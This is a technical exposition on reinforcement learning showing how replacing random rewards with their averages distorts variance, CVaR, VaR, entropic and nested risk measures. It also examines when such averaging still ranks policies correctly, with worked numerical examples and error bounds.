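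Replacing random rewards with their averages can remove all of the return's spread. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example with a single state and γ = ½ in which the true return is uniform between −2 and 2. A reward of 1 or −1, chosen by a fair coin flip at every step, produces exactly this distribution. A model that matches only the mean reward always gives a return of 0. Sherstan and colleagues use a similar test chain, which passes through four states in a fixed order and gives a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and variance 1 at each step. Without discounting, the total reward has mean 4 and variance 4, but it is always 4 when each reward is replaced with its average.

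The proof doesn't need the reward to be independent of the next state, only that the average reward is the same for every next state. The spread around that average can differ. The argument also applies when the reward is averaged separately for each next state, because that average is still the conditional mean given the path. Replacing taxi tips with averages can therefore increase the variance of the return only if the averages are taken across destinations, not if each tip is replaced with the average for its own destination.

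Without the condition on the policy, replacing rewards with their averages can increase the spread of the return. Suppose a fair coin flip gives a reward of 1 or −1, and the policy then takes an action that gives the opposite reward. The true total is always 0. The simplified total replaces the first reward with its average, 0, but keeps the second, so it is 1 or −1. This happens because the second action depends on the first reward. Policies that aim at a target also depend on the reward collected so far, so they can have this problem even when the reward noise is unrelated to the next state.

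### Rewards linked to the next state

When a reward is a fixed function of the transition, the path determines it. The conditional mean of G given the path is then G itself, not G′, so the first step of the proof fails.

In a two-step example with γ = ½, the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The process then moves to a state with reward 2 or a state with reward −2, also with equal probability, and stops after that reward. After discounting, the second reward contributes 1 or −1 to the return. The simplified model replaces the first reward with its average, 0, and keeps the second, so the variance of its return is always 1. The true variance depends on the correlation between the two rewards.

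| Relation between the two rewards | Possible true returns | Var(R) + 2γCov(R, v(S′)) | True variance | Simplified variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | −2, 0, 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Aligned | −2, 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 | 1 |

In the opposed case, the simplified return is a mean-preserving spread of the true return, which is the reverse of the result for unrelated noise. A decision maker who sees only the simplified model would infer a risk that does not exist.

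The loss ℓ is negative whenever the covariance is below −Var(R)/(2γ). Since no correlation can be lower than −1, this requires the standard deviation of the reward to be less than 2γ times the standard deviation of the next state's value. Averaging is therefore most likely to add variance when small rewards go with large, opposite changes in what follows. An example would be a small insurance premium refund that comes just before a change in health and goes to the people whose health gets worse.

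A negative covariance doesn't always reverse the result. The shop's true total over two periods is still a mean-preserving spread of its simplified total, even though the path determines both. Since the two totals have the same mean, this holds exactly when, for every target, the average shortfall is at least as large under the true total as under the simplified one. The totals listed earlier satisfy this condition.

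### Shaping rewards

People who design learning programs often add a bonus to the reward to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, the bonus for a move from s to s′ is

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state. With γ below 1 and no final step, the bonuses form a telescoping sum:

[γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)] + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + … = −Φ(S₀)

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Shaping therefore shifts every return from the same starting state by the same amount and doesn't change the variance.

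Averaging spoils the cancellation. The simplified bonus contains the expected potential of the next state, while the following step subtracts the actual potential. The sum of the bonuses becomes

−Φ(S₀) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ ( E[Φ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ,Aₜ] − Φ(Sₜ₊₁) )

Suppose there are no other rewards, γ is 0.9, and a fair coin at every step decides whether the next potential is 1 or −1. The true return from any given starting state has variance 0. Replacing the rewards with their averages raises the variance to 0.81/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.26. Multiplying the potential by 10 raises this to about 426, so there is no upper limit on how much variance averaging can add.

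With some shaping bonuses, averaging the rewards can also remove all the variance from the return. Let Φ be the value function of the policy under study. In the workshop, the potential is then 10 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. A day at full speed yields a shaped reward of 5 if the machine survives and −20 if it breaks, and a repair yields 0. These shaped rewards are the temporal-difference errors δ. Their averages are all 0, so the simplified return is always 0, but the variance of the true return from a working machine is still 127.0. Two designers who start with the same problem and add different harmless bonuses can therefore get very different variances once they average the rewards.

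### Does simplification lower the variance?

In their paper on state augmentation, Ma and Yu remark that replacing random rewards with their averages gives a smaller variance. They saw this in a simulated shop and explain it with the analysis of variance. If the possible rewards are grouped by current state, the total variance is the variance between groups plus the variance within groups, and averaging removes the variance within groups.

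For the reward at a single step, this reasoning is a complete proof:

Var(Rₜ) = Var(r′(Sₜ,Aₜ)) + E[Var(Rₜ | Sₜ,Aₜ)]

The last term cannot be negative. But the variance of a return also includes the covariances between rewards at different steps. For t < u, averaging removes Cov(εₜ, r′(Sᵤ,Aᵤ)), which can be positive or negative, from the covariance between Rₜ and Rᵤ. In the opposed case above, averaging lowers the variance of the first reward from 1 to 0, consistent with the remark, but raises the variance of the return from 0 to 1.

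Ma and Yu's observation about their shop example is correct. The shop operates over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.95, pays a holding cost of 1 for each unit in stock at the start of a period, and always restocks to two units. Replacing the random rewards with their averages removes 32 − 22.8 = 9.2 of variance per period, before discounting. The true variance of the return is about 145.3, compared with 50.9 in the simplified model.

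A small change in the costs reverses this. If storage becomes free and the fixed cost of an order rises from 4 to 5, the variance of the takings is still 32, but the covariance term becomes −34.2. The true variance is then about 85.6, below the simplified variance of 108.2. Leftover stock is more valuable under these costs, so low takings on one day lead to a bigger saving later. The remark is therefore correct for the one example and for single rewards, but it is not a general rule for returns, even in an ordinary inventory problem.

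### What else disappears besides variance

The full distribution has its own recursion, the distributional Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, it says that

G(s) has the same distribution as R + γG(S′)

where R and S′ come from the same transition. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward's density as p(r | s,a,s′), so it can depend on the next state. They treat the reward and the later return as independent only once that state is given. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) likewise draws the state, reward and next state together. The name can be confusing, because Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, also use it for an equation that chooses the policy.

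In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) assume that the reward, the transition and the next return are independent, which they call "the usual assumption". It is fine for the scratch cards but not for the shop. They prove that applying the equation repeatedly brings any starting guess closer to a single solution. The same is true with r′ in place of R, but the solution is then the distribution of G′, so convergence does not show that the distribution is the right one.

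A method that learns from observed transitions can preserve the link between the reward and the next state without modelling it. In the version of their algorithm that assumes a normal distribution, Morimura and colleagues move the estimated variance towards δ² plus γ² times the next state's variance. The reward and next state in δ come from the same observed transition, so the update follows the general variance recursion.

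Taking powers of the distributional equation shows which other information disappears. If mₖ(s) is the average of Gᵏ from state s, and m₀ = 1, then

mₖ(s) = Σⱼ C(k,j) γᵏ⁻ʲ E[Rʲ mₖ₋ⱼ(S′) | s], with j running from 0 to k

where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k. The mean needs only E[R]. The second moment also needs E[R²] and E[R v(S′)]. The third adds E[R³], E[R² v(S′)] and E[R m₂(S′)]. The simplification puts r′ in place of R in every one of these. It therefore loses both the reward's own higher moments and its links with the moments of what follows.

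Liu and Liu (1997) note in *Markov Decision Programming* that Sobel also gave a formula for the k-th moment. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the first K moments of the return can be calculated without knowing anything about the later return except its first K moments at the next states. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that, with discounting, moments are the only families of expected utilities with this property. Some objectives depend on all the moments, as Bäuerle and colleagues show for exponential utility by writing it as an infinite series in the moments of the total reward.

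The simplified total can therefore have the right variance but the wrong distribution. Suppose, without discounting, that the next state gives a reward of 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The first reward is −18 when the next is 9 and 2 when the next is −1, so it averages 0. Its variance is 36, and twice its covariance with the next reward is −36, so the formula correctly gives zero for the variance lost. Both totals have mean 0 and variance 9. But the true total is −9 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, while the simplified total is 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so averaging turns a rare large loss into a rare large gain.

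## Proofs about risk measures: which change, and in which direction

A simplified total can have the right variance but a rare gain where the original total has a rare loss. The error in the variance therefore doesn't determine the errors in the other risk measures, and each needs its own argument.

In a problem with a single random reward X, the simplified return is the constant E[X]. A measure that has the same value for X and E[X] for every X depends only on the mean. Every other measure changes in at least some problems, so the remaining questions are the direction and size of the error. Below, a simplified figure is "too favourable" if it makes the return look better or safer than it is.

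### Noise unrelated to the next state

If the reward noise is independent of the next state and the policy depends only on the state, the true return G is a mean-preserving spread of the simplified return G′, as shown earlier, so the variance of G′ is less than or equal to that of G.

For CVaR, the direction follows from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use to optimize it:

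CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }

The expectation is the average shortfall below b. Since max(b − g, 0) is a convex function of g, a spread can't reduce it on average for any b. The expression in braces is therefore no higher for G than for G′ at any b, so its maximum over b is no higher either. This means the simplified CVaR is either exact or too favourable.

For example, an insurer collects a premium of 10 and has a 0.1 chance of paying a claim of 100. The result is 10 or −90, with an average of 0. At α = 0.25, the true CVaR is (0.1 × (−90) + 0.15 × 10)/0.25 = −30, but replacing the result with its average gives a CVaR of 0.

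The result extends to spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002. In the definition that Kastner and colleagues use, a spectral measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles,

ρ_φ(G) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u(G) du

where the weights φ(u) are never negative, never increase with u, and integrate to 1. A bad outcome thus gets at least as much weight as a better one. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 1/α on the lowest fraction α, and 0 elsewhere, gives CVaR. The weights φ(u) = 2(1 − u) give the average of the worse of two independent draws, which for the insurer is 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 90 = −9.

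Moghimi and Ku also write a spectral measure as an average of CVaRs at different levels. The simplified figure is either correct or too favourable at every level, so the same is true for the average.

Expected utility follows the same rule if the utility function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds no more utility than the one before. For a risk seeker, whose utility function is convex, the error changes sign and the simplified figure is too low.

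The property behind these results is called dilatation monotonicity. *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) defines a risk measure as dilatation monotone if replacing a random quantity with its conditional average never increases the risk. The definition applies directly here because G′ is the average of G given the path.

### Quantiles and targets

VaR is not dilatation monotone, so averaging the rewards can raise or lower it. At level 0.25, averaging lowers the insurer's VaR from 10 to 0, which is too unfavourable. At level 0.05, it raises the VaR from −90 to 0, which is far too favourable. The probability of reaching a target can also move in either direction. Averaging lowers the probability of making at least 5 from 0.9 to 0, and raises the probability of losing no more than 10 from 0.9 to 1.

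For the same insurer at level 0.25, replacing random rewards with their averages makes VaR too low and CVaR too high. Both are 0 in the simplified model, but the true VaR is 10 and the true CVaR is −30.

Errors in both directions are unavoidable whenever the distribution changes at all. The mean of any return is the plain average of its quantiles, and G and G′ have the same mean, so

∫₀¹ [VaR_u(G) − VaR_u(G′)] du = 0

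If the quantiles differ, the difference must be positive at some levels and negative at others. A similar argument works for targets, because the signed area between the curves P(G ≥ x) and P(G′ ≥ x) is also zero. Neither argument assumes anything about the noise or the policy. Someone who reports a single VaR from averaged rewards therefore can't know the sign of the error without knowing more about the distribution.

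In the infinite-horizon version of the shop, Ma and Yu use normal approximations to compare the best achievable probabilities for all targets. The largest difference between the true and simplified curves is about 0.150.

Averaging can also invalidate a guarantee. Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR) is the best lower bound on VaR that exponential averages of the return can provide:

EVaR_α(G) = sup over β < 0 of { (1/β) ln E[exp(βG)] − (1/β) ln α }

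Marthe and colleagues use EVaR as a cautious substitute because it is never above CVaR, which is never above VaR. After averaging, these inequalities hold only among the risk measures of G′, so the EVaR of G′ can exceed the true VaR. For the insurer, the simplified EVaR is 0 at every level, which is 90 above the true VaR at level 0.05.

### Rewards linked to the next state

When the reward depends on the next state, every one-sided result above can reverse. The two-step example shows this. Its first reward is 1 or −1, and its second adds 1 or −1 after discounting. The simplified return is 1 or −1 in all three cases.

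| Relation between the two rewards | CVaR, α = 0.25 | Entropic risk, β = −1 | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | −2 | −0.87 | −2 |
| Aligned | −2 | −1.33 | −2 |
| Simplified, all cases | −1 | −0.43 | −1 |

In the opposed case, the simplified return is a mean-preserving spread of the true one. CVaR, all spectral measures and every risk-averse expected utility are therefore either correct or too pessimistic when computed from the simplified return. The same proofs apply with G and G′ swapped.

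Sometimes neither return is a spread of the other, and then the sign of the error depends on the level α, even for CVaR. In the earlier example with the correct variance, the true total is −9 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, while the simplified total is 9 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the true CVaR is −9 and the simplified one is −1. At α = 0.5, both are −1. At α = 0.9, the true CVaR is about −0.11 and the simplified one is still −1. With the same policy and the same averaged rewards, a very cautious owner using the simplified model would therefore underestimate the risk, and a mildly cautious one would overestimate it.

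### Entropic risk without discounting

Entropic risk allows a more exact answer, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Let ε be the surprise after action a in state s, and define

K(s,a;θ) = ln E[exp(θε) | s,a]

This is the cumulant generating function of the noise. Expanding it in powers of θ gives

K(s,a;θ) = θ²σ²/2 + θ³κ₃/6 + θ⁴κ₄/24 + …

where σ² is the variance of the surprise, κ₃ is its average cube, which is negative when the noise contains rare large losses, and κ₄ depends on how heavy the tails are. There is no term in θ alone because the surprise has mean zero.

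Again suppose that the noise is independent of the next state and that the policy looks only at the state. Given the path, the surprises are independent of one another, so without discounting

E[exp(βG) | path] = exp( βG′ + Σₜ K(Sₜ,Aₜ;β) )

Averaging over paths, taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the entropic risk of G:

(1/β) ln E[ exp( β Σₜ { r′(Sₜ,Aₜ) + K(Sₜ,Aₜ;β)/β } ) ]

The true entropic risk is therefore the entropic risk of a process whose reward at each step is r′ plus the correction

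K/β = βσ²/2 + β²κ₃/6 + β³κ₄/24 + …

By Jensen's inequality K is never negative, so for a risk-averse β the correction is a charge. Simplification leaves this charge out. If the noise has the same distribution after every state and action, the error over T steps is exactly T × K(β)/β. Otherwise it lies between the smallest and largest total charge along any path, with more influence from paths on which G′ is low. (The charge could also be put back into the reward, which leads to one of the repairs discussed later.)

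Two kinds of noise with the same variance can have very different charges. The two totals above, a rare loss of 9 and a rare gain of 9, both have mean 0 and variance 9. As surprises at a single step, their charges at β = −1 are 6.70 and 0.89 respectively.

The recursion in Marthe and colleagues' paper adds the entropic risk of the current reward to the entropic risk of what follows. This is exact for the fixed rewards they assume, and for random rewards whose noise is independent of the next state. If the reward is linked to the next state, the entropic risk of the total return is no longer the sum of these two terms.

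### Discounting makes risk aversion fade

With discounting, the return from the first step is R + γG₁, where G₁ is the return from the next step onwards. Then

exp(β(R + γG₁)) = exp(βR) × exp((βγ)G₁)

The parameter applied to G₁ is βγ rather than β. After t steps it is βγᵗ, so the decision maker becomes less averse to risk with each step. At γ = 0.95, risk aversion halves after about 14 steps and falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 45.

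*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example of this effect. Every second step, a player enters a lottery with a prize of 7. The player can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and accept a 20% chance. With γ = 0.95 and β = −1, the best plan is to take the money and the 20% chance in the first four lotteries, then pay for the 80% chance in every later one. The entropic risk of this plan is about 22.8, compared with about 21.4 for always paying for the 80% chance and about 15.6 for always taking the 20% chance.

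Now suppose that someone records each prize with its draw and then averages it. For the player who always pays, the result is the mean,

(−1 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 7)/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 44.3

which is more than twice the correct 21.4. Even with risk aversion fading, the early lotteries are enough to produce a large error.

In general, the adjustment for the noise at step t is K(Sₜ,Aₜ;βγᵗ)/β, or roughly (β/2)γ²ᵗσ². It shrinks in proportion to γ²ᵗ, faster than the discounted rewards, which scale with γᵗ. If the possible values of a surprise span a range of at most D, Hoeffding's lemma gives K(θ) ≤ θ²D²/8, so the total error is at most |β|D²/(8(1 − γ²)), or about 1.3 |β|D² at γ = 0.95.

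Without discounting, risk aversion stays at β throughout. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prove that a stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, is then optimal for entropic risk if the process is sure to end. Because risk aversion is constant, noise late in a run affects the risk measure as much as noise at the start, and the error from replacing rewards with their averages grows in proportion to the length of the run.

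### The small-β approximation

For β close to 0, entropic risk is close to

E[G] + (β/2) Var(G)

The formula is exact for a normally distributed return. It also gives a quick estimate of the error from averaging, namely β/2 times the variance that averaging removes. The error changes sign if averaging adds variance. The formula requires no assumption about the noise because it uses only the mean and variance of each return.

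The two distributions with mean 0 and variance 9 show how far the approximation can be trusted.

| β | Exact, rare loss of 9 | Exact, rare gain of 9 | Approximation for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.046 | −0.044 | −0.045 |
| −0.1 | −0.59 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −6.70 | −0.89 | −4.5 |
| −10 | −8.77 | −0.99 | −45 |

The approximation is good at β = −0.01. At β = −0.1, it is off by about a quarter, in opposite directions for the two distributions. At β = −10, it is below −9, the worst return either distribution can produce. Exact entropic risk can never go below the worst return, but the approximation falls without limit as β decreases.

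The rare loss in the table is the true total from the earlier example, and the rare gain is the simplified total. At β = −0.1, the entropic risk is −0.59 for the true total and −0.35 for the simplified one. The approximation gives −0.45 for both, so anyone who uses it would wrongly conclude that averaging did no harm.

The approximation requires β times the spread of the return to be small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, returns can range from 0 to 20, so even β = −0.1 is not especially small. Ma and Yu tested the approximation in a simulated two-state process. For β between −0.1 and 0.1, it was close to the simulated values when they used the true variance, but not when they used the variance from averaged rewards. For β between −3 and 3, it failed even with the true variance.

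### Nested risk

For a nested measure, the comparison is between

ρ(R + γV(S′)) and r′ + ρ(γV(S′))

In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) keep a cost inside the risk measure ρ if it depends on the next state. Some later theory covers only rewards that don't depend on the next state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a fixed reward for each state and action, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) also puts the reward outside the risk measure. If a user averages random rewards to fit these definitions, the calculation includes no penalty for the reward noise.

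In the workshop, let ρ be CVaR at α = 0.25. At full speed, a breakdown has probability 0.2, so it makes up four fifths of the worst quarter, and days without a breakdown make up the remaining fifth. With γ = ½, the nested values of the full-speed policy satisfy

V(working) = 0.8 [−10 + ½V(broken)] + 0.2 [10 + ½V(working)]

V(broken) = −5 + ½V(working)

The solution is about −11.4 for a working machine and −10.7 for a broken one. The broken machine is worth slightly more because repairing it, at a certain cost, delays the next risky day.

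With averaged takings, the first equation becomes

V(working) = 6 + 0.8 × ½V(broken) + 0.2 × ½V(working)

and the values are about 5.7 and −2.1. Averaging has turned a nested value of −11.4 into 5.7. Half speed is worth 8 in both calculations, so the owner would choose it either way, but the risk figure for full speed is badly wrong.

The sign of the difference also reverses here when the reward and γV(S′) are negatively related. Suppose γV(S′) is 4 or −4 with equal probability, and the reward R is −2 when γV(S′) is 4 and 2 when it is −4. Then R + γV(S′) is 2 or −2, and its CVaR at level 0.25 is −2. Replacing the reward with its average, 0, gives a CVaR of 0 + (−4) = −4.

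When the reward noise is unrelated to the next state, the simplified nested value is either correct or too favourable for CVaR, all spectral measures and risk-averse entropic risk, because R + γV(S′) is a mean-preserving spread of r′ + γV(S′) at each step. If the true value is below the simplified one at one step, the difference carries into the step before, so the errors accumulate and can't cancel. For nested VaR, the simplified value can be too high or too low, as in the insurer's single-step example.

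Averaging rewards can cause much larger errors in nested risk measures than in static ones. Suppose each step's reward is 1 or −1, decided by a fair coin flip, with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.5. After averaging, every reward is 0, so the nested and static CVaR are both 0. Before averaging, the nested CVaR is −1 at every step, for a total of −1/(1 − γ) = −20. The static CVaR is only about −2.6 if the return is roughly normal, because gains and losses partly offset each other over a run.

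### Worst-case objectives

The most cautious objective is the worst return that has any chance of occurring. This is the limit of CVaR as α approaches 0, and of entropic risk as β approaches minus infinity. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) lists its loss version, the maximum loss, among the coherent risk measures, which include CVaR but not VaR. The survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) credits Coraluppi and Marcus with connecting entropic risk to worst-case control in 1999.

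Averaging removes rare bad rewards from a worst-case objective. Suppose a step's reward is usually 1 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being −1,000. The average is 0.8999, which gives no sign of a possible loss, while the true worst case is −1,000. If the chance of the loss falls to one in a million, the average rises to about 0.999 but the worst case stays the same. The error is therefore largest for the rarest disasters, which are the main reason for using a worst-case objective.

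Linked rewards can again reverse the error, making the simplified worst case too low. In the opposed two-step case, the true return is always 0, but the simplified worst case is −1. In the two-period shop, the error is in the more common direction, with a true worst total of −6 and a simplified one of 0.

Ma and Yu remark that worst-case measures based on expectations might not need their correction for averaged rewards. The remark fits a different kind of worst case, in which the decision maker is unsure of the transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best average return under the least favourable candidate. Averaging the rewards is harmless here because each candidate is judged by its average return, but the rewards must be averaged again for each candidate. In the workshop, the average reward at full speed is 6 if the chance of a breakdown is 0.2. If the least favourable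 candidate has a chance of 0.4, the average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A program that stored the 6 and then changed only the transition probabilities would still use 6, and would prefer full speed to half speed for that day's takings.

The same mistake occurs with CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner restate a theorem that, under mild conditions, a coherent measure equals the least favourable of the averages taken under a set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR, these alternatives can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. Averaging the rewards first uses the original probabilities, before CVaR has given more weight to the bad outcomes.

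### How large the CVaR error can be

Suppose the standard deviation of the surprise at any single step, given the state and action, is at most σ. Surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of G − G′ is at most

σ √(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ/√(1 − γ²)

CVaR is an average over the lowest fraction α of the quantiles. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) restates the resulting bound in its own convention: two CVaRs differ by at most 1/α times the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between matching quantiles. That distance is no larger than the average of |G − G′|, which in turn is no larger than the standard deviation of G − G′. So

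|CVaR_α(G) − CVaR_α(G′)| ≤ (1/α) × σ/√(1 − γ²)

The bound holds for every kind of reward noise, whether or not it is linked to the next state.

For a spectral measure, the weight on the very worst outcomes, φ(0), replaces 1/α and must be finite. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) imposes an equivalent condition on the mixture of CVaRs to calculate how a small change in a distribution affects a spectral measure. The worst-case objective has no finite φ(0), and no bound based on σ is possible for it.

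At γ = 0.95, 1/√(1 − γ²) is about 3.2, so the CVaR error is at most 3.2σ/α. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 20. With σ = 0.1, the error is at most 1.3 at α = 0.25, or about 6% of that range, and at most 6.4 at α = 0.05, or about a third. With σ = 0.5, the largest value possible for such rewards, the bound at α = 0.05 is 32, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range.

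The description of CVaR through alternative probabilities gives a better bound. Let w be the factor by which an alternative multiplies the probability of each outcome. Its average is 1 and it never exceeds 1/α, so its variance is at most 1/α − 1. Since G − G′ has mean zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E[w(G − G′)]| = |E[(w − 1)(G − G′)]| ≤ √((1 − α)/α) × σ/√(1 − γ²)

and this limits the CVaR error too. At α = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, it is about 14σ instead of 64σ. With σ = 0.5, that is 7 out of a range of 20.

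The actual error can be much smaller than both bounds. In the two-period shop, where the standard deviation of G − G′ is √54, the first bound at α = 1/8 is 58.8 and the second is 19.4, while the actual error is 3.

As γ approaches 1, the bound grows more slowly than the return. The ratio of 1/√(1 − γ²) to 1/(1 − γ) is 0.16 at γ = 0.95 and 0.07 at γ = 0.99. Averaging the rewards therefore matters less for static CVaR in long problems, relative to the scale of the return, provided that α is not tiny. This does not hold for nested CVaR, because the better bound applies separately at each step and the errors add up, so the limit is √((1 − α)/α) × σ/(1 − γ). The coin, with its nested value of −20, reaches this limit.

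The change in VaR has no bound in terms of σ and α, because a small change in probability can move a quantile across a wide gap between outcomes. If no surprise is larger than δ in either direction, however, G and G′ differ by at most δ/(1 − γ) on every run. The same bound then applies to the difference between their VaRs, between their worst cases, and between their values under any other measure that never falls when the return rises and increases by c when a constant c is added to the return.

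### Direction of the error for each measure

The second column assumes that the noise is independent of the next state and that the policy looks only at the state.

| Measure | Unrelated noise | Reward linked to the next state | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | None | 0 |
| Variance | Too low or right | Either way | Exact formula for a fixed policy |
| CVaR, α < 1 | Too favourable or right | Either way, and can depend on α | At most √((1 − α)/α) × σ/√(1 − γ²) |
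| Spectral measures | Too favourable or right | Either way | At most φ(0) × σ/√(1 − γ²) |
| Risk-averse expected utility | Too favourable or right | Either way | Depends on the utility function |
| Entropic risk, β < 0 | Too favourable or right | Either way | About (β/2) × variance lost, for small β |
| Entropic risk, β > 0 | Too unfavourable or right | Either way | Same formula |
| EVaR | Too favourable or right | Either way | At most δ/(1 − γ) |
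| VaR, probability of a target | Both ways, depending on the level or target | Both ways, depending on the level or target | VaR: at most δ/(1 − γ) |
| Nested CVaR | Too favourable or right | Either way | At most √((1 − α)/α) × σ/(1 − γ) |
| Nested VaR | Either way | Either way | At most δ/(1 − γ) |
| Worst return | Too favourable or right | Either way | At most δ/(1 − γ) |

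## When the simplified reward ranks policies correctly

Inaccurate risk figures are good enough for choosing a policy if they rank the policies correctly, as they do when the error is the same for every policy. Replacing random rewards with their averages always preserves the ranking for some objectives, and for others it does so under conditions that a user can check.

### Objectives that use only averages

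Averaging keeps the order of policies by expected return, as shown earlier. To see what this depends on, let d_π(s,a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counted as γᵗ. The expected return is then

E[G] = Σₛ,ₐ d_π(s,a) r′(s,a)

Only the averaged rewards appear in this sum. Policies also keep the same order when ranked by long-run average reward. For any number of steps T, the expected total divided by T is the same with both kinds of reward, so its limit as T grows is too.

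Averaging random costs also doesn't affect whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost. Suppose a courier firm maximizes expected profit while keeping the expected cost of accidents below 20. A policy with a 10% chance of a cost of 100, and no cost otherwise, has an expected cost of 10 and meets the limit with or without averaging. But averaging can hide violations of a limit on probabilities. If the firm allows at most a 5% chance of a cost above 50, this policy breaks the rule, yet it appears to comply after averaging because its cost is then always 10.

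### Changed transition probabilities

Both factors in the formula above depend on the transition probabilities, so a stored r′ stays correct only while those probabilities stay fixed. Suppose a robot receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for failing, and succeeds half the time. The simplified reward for trying is 0.5, so the robot should choose another action that always gives a reward of 0.7. New wheels then raise the chance of success to 0.9. Trying is now worth 0.9 on average, but a program that uses the stored 0.5 will keep choosing the other action. The original reward would have led to the right choice, because it is assigned to the outcome rather than the attempt.

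*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines S′-redistribution as any change to a transition-based reward that preserves each state-action pair's average reward over next states. Averaging is one example. If an action succeeds with probability 0.5, rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure can become 3 and −2, or 0.5 and 0.5. The simplified reward is the version that doesn't depend on the next state, which here is 0.5 for both outcomes.

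They prove that the Q-function of a policy, which gives the expected return after each action, determines the reward only up to S′-redistribution. Rearranging the Bellman equation shows why:

r′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Someone who knows the Q-function, the policy and the transition probabilities can recover the averages, but nothing else about the reward.

This matters in reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from behaviour or from people's judgments. Skalse and colleagues show that if the transition probabilities change for some action, S′-redistribution under the old probabilities can give that action any average reward at all under the new ones. In the robot's case, let x be the reward for success and y the reward for failure. To match the old average and produce a new average of L, they must satisfy

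0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.9x + 0.1y = L

Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so a solution exists for every L. For L = −3, the solution is x = −3.875 and y = 4.875. A program that had learned these rewards would choose correctly when the chance of success was 0.5, but would accept almost any alternative to avoid the goal once the chance rose to 0.9.

A stale average of the actual reward is a milder case. If an action's possible rewards span a range D, and the change moves a total probability q from some next states to others, the stored average is wrong by at most qD. For the robot, q is 0.4 and D is 1, and the error equals the bound, 0.4.

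### Which reward changes keep the order

For given transition probabilities and a given discount factor, two reward functions rank policies by expected return in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by one or more of S′-redistribution, potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

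The formula with d_π suggests why the list is complete. The expected return is a linear function of the visit counts. Leaving aside rewards that make all policies equal, two linear functions order the possible sets of visit counts identically only if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Shaping bonuses are the changes that add the same constant for every policy, and redistribution doesn't change the function.

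Preserving only the best policy is a weaker requirement than preserving the whole ranking. With one state and three actions, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 have the same best action as rewards of 3, 1 and 2, but the other two actions swap places. Skalse and colleagues recommend caution with the weaker requirement, because learning programs often stop at a policy that isn't the best, and the rest of the ranking then affects the result. Averaging preserves the whole ranking, so it meets the stricter requirement.

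If every average r′(s,a) is wrong by at most η, each policy's expected return is wrong by at most η/(1−γ), and the policy that looks best has an expected return at most 2η/(1−γ) below the optimum. Skalse and Abate define a family of distances between reward functions that describes the effect of errors more precisely. To compute one of these distances, a program removes differences due to redistribution and shaping, rescales what remains, and measures the distance between the two results. The distance from a reward to its simplified version is zero, and a small distance guarantees a small loss of expected return.

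These guarantees also depend on fixed transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate show that reward functions that fit the learner's data equally well under the old probabilities can be as far apart as possible under new ones, however small the change. The problem is usually milder than this result suggests, because their distance measure ignores the scale of the rewards. If the robot's success chance rises from 0.5 to 0.51, a new average of −3 requires a reward of −174.5 for success, which can be ruled out if rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1.

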